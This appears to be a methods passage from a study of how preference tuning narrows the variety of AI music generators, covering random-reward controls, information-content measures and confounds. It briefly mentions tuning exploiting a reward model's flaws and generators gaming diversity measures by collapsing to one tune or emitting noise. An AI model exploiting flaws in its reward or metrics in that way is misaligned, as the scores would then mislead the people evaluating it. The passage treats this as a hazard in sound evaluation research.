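The relationship between tuning strength and variety in music need not be a straight line. In the earlier example with a common tune and a rare one, moderate tuning increased variety before stronger tuning reduced it. A rise in variety at large values of β, followed by a fall as β decreases, would therefore still fit the theory.

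When drawing conclusions about a tuning method, the independent unit is the training run, not the prompt. Fifteen runs is a small sample, since *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for this kind of statistical test at about 50 groups. It also notes that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%. Plotting every run separately would be more informative than a single significance test.

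### Separating the reward from the rest of training

The comparison should start from the checkpoint just before preference tuning, since supervised fine-tuning may already have removed much of the variety. Researchers can train two more copies of that checkpoint as controls. One would learn to imitate randomly chosen outputs of its own, for as many updates as the tuned model received, so any narrowing in it would come from the additional training. The other would learn to imitate only the preferred pieces. If it narrowed as much as a model tuned with DPO, the selection of examples would be enough to explain the loss of variety, without DPO's comparison with rejected pieces.

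A useful control for reinforcement learning is to replace the reward with a random one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this control on language models, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A random reward contains no information about quality, but it could still narrow the output.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical language model with GRPO on random rewards and no KL penalty. GRPO usually includes clipping, which limits how much an update can gain from raising the probability of any one token; the limit in these runs was 20%. The model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens.

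The effect of random rewards also depends on the starting model. For a choice between two options without clipping, their formula predicts that random rewards tend to lower entropy if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and to raise entropy if its probability is higher. The control therefore has to start from the same model and use the same settings as the real run. *SMART*'s published formula has no clipping, so its control might behave more like the unclipped runs. However, switching clipping off can destabilise training, as happened in another model after about 150 steps.

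Suppose training with random rewards lowers IC given the other outputs by 0.3 bits, and training with the real reward lowers it by 1.8 bits. Most of the narrowing then depends on what the reward favours. If both lower it by about the same amount, the training algorithm is the more likely cause.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also used an inverted reward, which favours wrong answers. In music, researchers could reverse the scores so that training favours pieces the reward model rates poorly. If variety falls with both the normal and reversed scores, strong optimisation in either direction may be enough to narrow the output. If it falls only with the normal scores, the more likely explanation is the particular kind of music the reward model rates highly.

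### Comparing outputs of similar quality

Some of the lost variety may have been mistakes. Suppose listeners judge 30% of the base model's pieces faulty, and these have an average IC of 4.0 bits per note given the other outputs. For the overall average to be 2.8, the acceptable pieces must average about 2.3, the same as Z. If Z makes no such mistakes, and removing the faulty pieces from the training set changes little, then Z has lost no variety among acceptable pieces. X and Y would still be 1.3 bits per note below the base model's acceptable pieces.

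Listeners should judge the pieces without knowing which model wrote them. The reward model's scores would be a poor substitute, because tuning may have exploited its flaws.

Filtering also leaves sets of different sizes. When Karouzos and colleagues tested models on one set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and the tuned versions gave about 15. In a musical comparison, researchers should draw equal numbers of acceptable pieces from each model for every prompt, since a smaller training set raises IC. They would have to drop prompts with only one or two acceptable pieces from either model, which could bias the comparison towards easy prompts.

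### How the comparison can go wrong

Several problems can look like a change in variety, but most leave signs.

| Problem | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different note density or length | Bits per note and bits per piece or per second point in different directions | Compare the same number of notes from the start of each piece |
| Transcription errors | Isolated notes with very high IC, or results that change with the transcription method | Correct a sample from each model by hand |
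| Corpus in the wrong style | High IC even for human pieces in the requested style | Retrain on suitable music |
| Low-temperature sampling | The gap shrinks when both models use the same settings | Generate both sets again |
| Memorised training pieces | A few outputs with very low corpus IC and long exact matches to human music | Search the generator's training data |
| Too few samples | IC given the other outputs keeps falling as the training set grows | Plot IC against the number of training outputs |
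| A generator tuned on the measure | The measure improves while other metrics and listeners' ratings do not | Use a scorer that played no part in tuning |

Preference tuning can change the length of pieces, as it did in *SMART*, and length alone can change the average bits per note. Suppose the first five notes of every piece carry 4 bits each, because there is little context, and the rest carry 2. A 20-note piece then averages 2.5 bits per note and a 70-note piece 2.1, although the two are equally predictable at every position.

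A maximum length can also distort the comparison. Bjare and colleagues stopped their generator at a length that covered 80% of the tunes in their collection, and kept both the finished pieces and those cut off by the limit. If one model reaches the limit more often, fewer of its pieces will have an ending. Researchers should report how often each model reaches the limit, and could leave the endings out of the main comparison.

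Memorisation is harder to judge, since human composers also borrow. Yin (2022), in *New evaluation methods for automatic music generation*, measured how much composers in a corpus borrow from themselves and each other, and used this as a baseline for generated music. The originality of music from Music Transformer, a neural network, fell below the baseline's 95% interval, while music from MAIA Markov, a simpler system, stayed within it. Music Transformer's output also became less original with longer training. Running the same analysis before and after preference tuning would show whether copying had become more common. Lerch and colleagues note that copied music is often hard to identify, so a search for exact matches will miss some cases.

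If developers tuned generators on these measures, the measures would stop being reliable evidence. Rewarding low corpus IC would favour complete collapse, as Franca and Tong showed for perplexity. The ideal output would be one very ordinary tune. Rewarding high IC given the other outputs would encourage noise. A generator that picked among the 12 pitch names at random would score almost 3.6 bits per note, well above the base model's 2.8 bits in the example.
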